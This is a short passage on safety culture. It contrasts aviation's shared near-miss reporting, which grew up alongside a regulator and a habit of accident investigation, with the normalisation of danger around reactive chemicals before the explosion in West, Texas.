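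Aviation uses near misses better than any other industry considered here. Victor describes a system in which airlines report their own failures and one another's, and everyone learns from them. But that system developed when aviation already had a regulator and a habit of investigating accidents. Where neither exists, small failures can lead people to accept the danger, as seems to have happened with reactive chemicals before the explosion in West, Texas.
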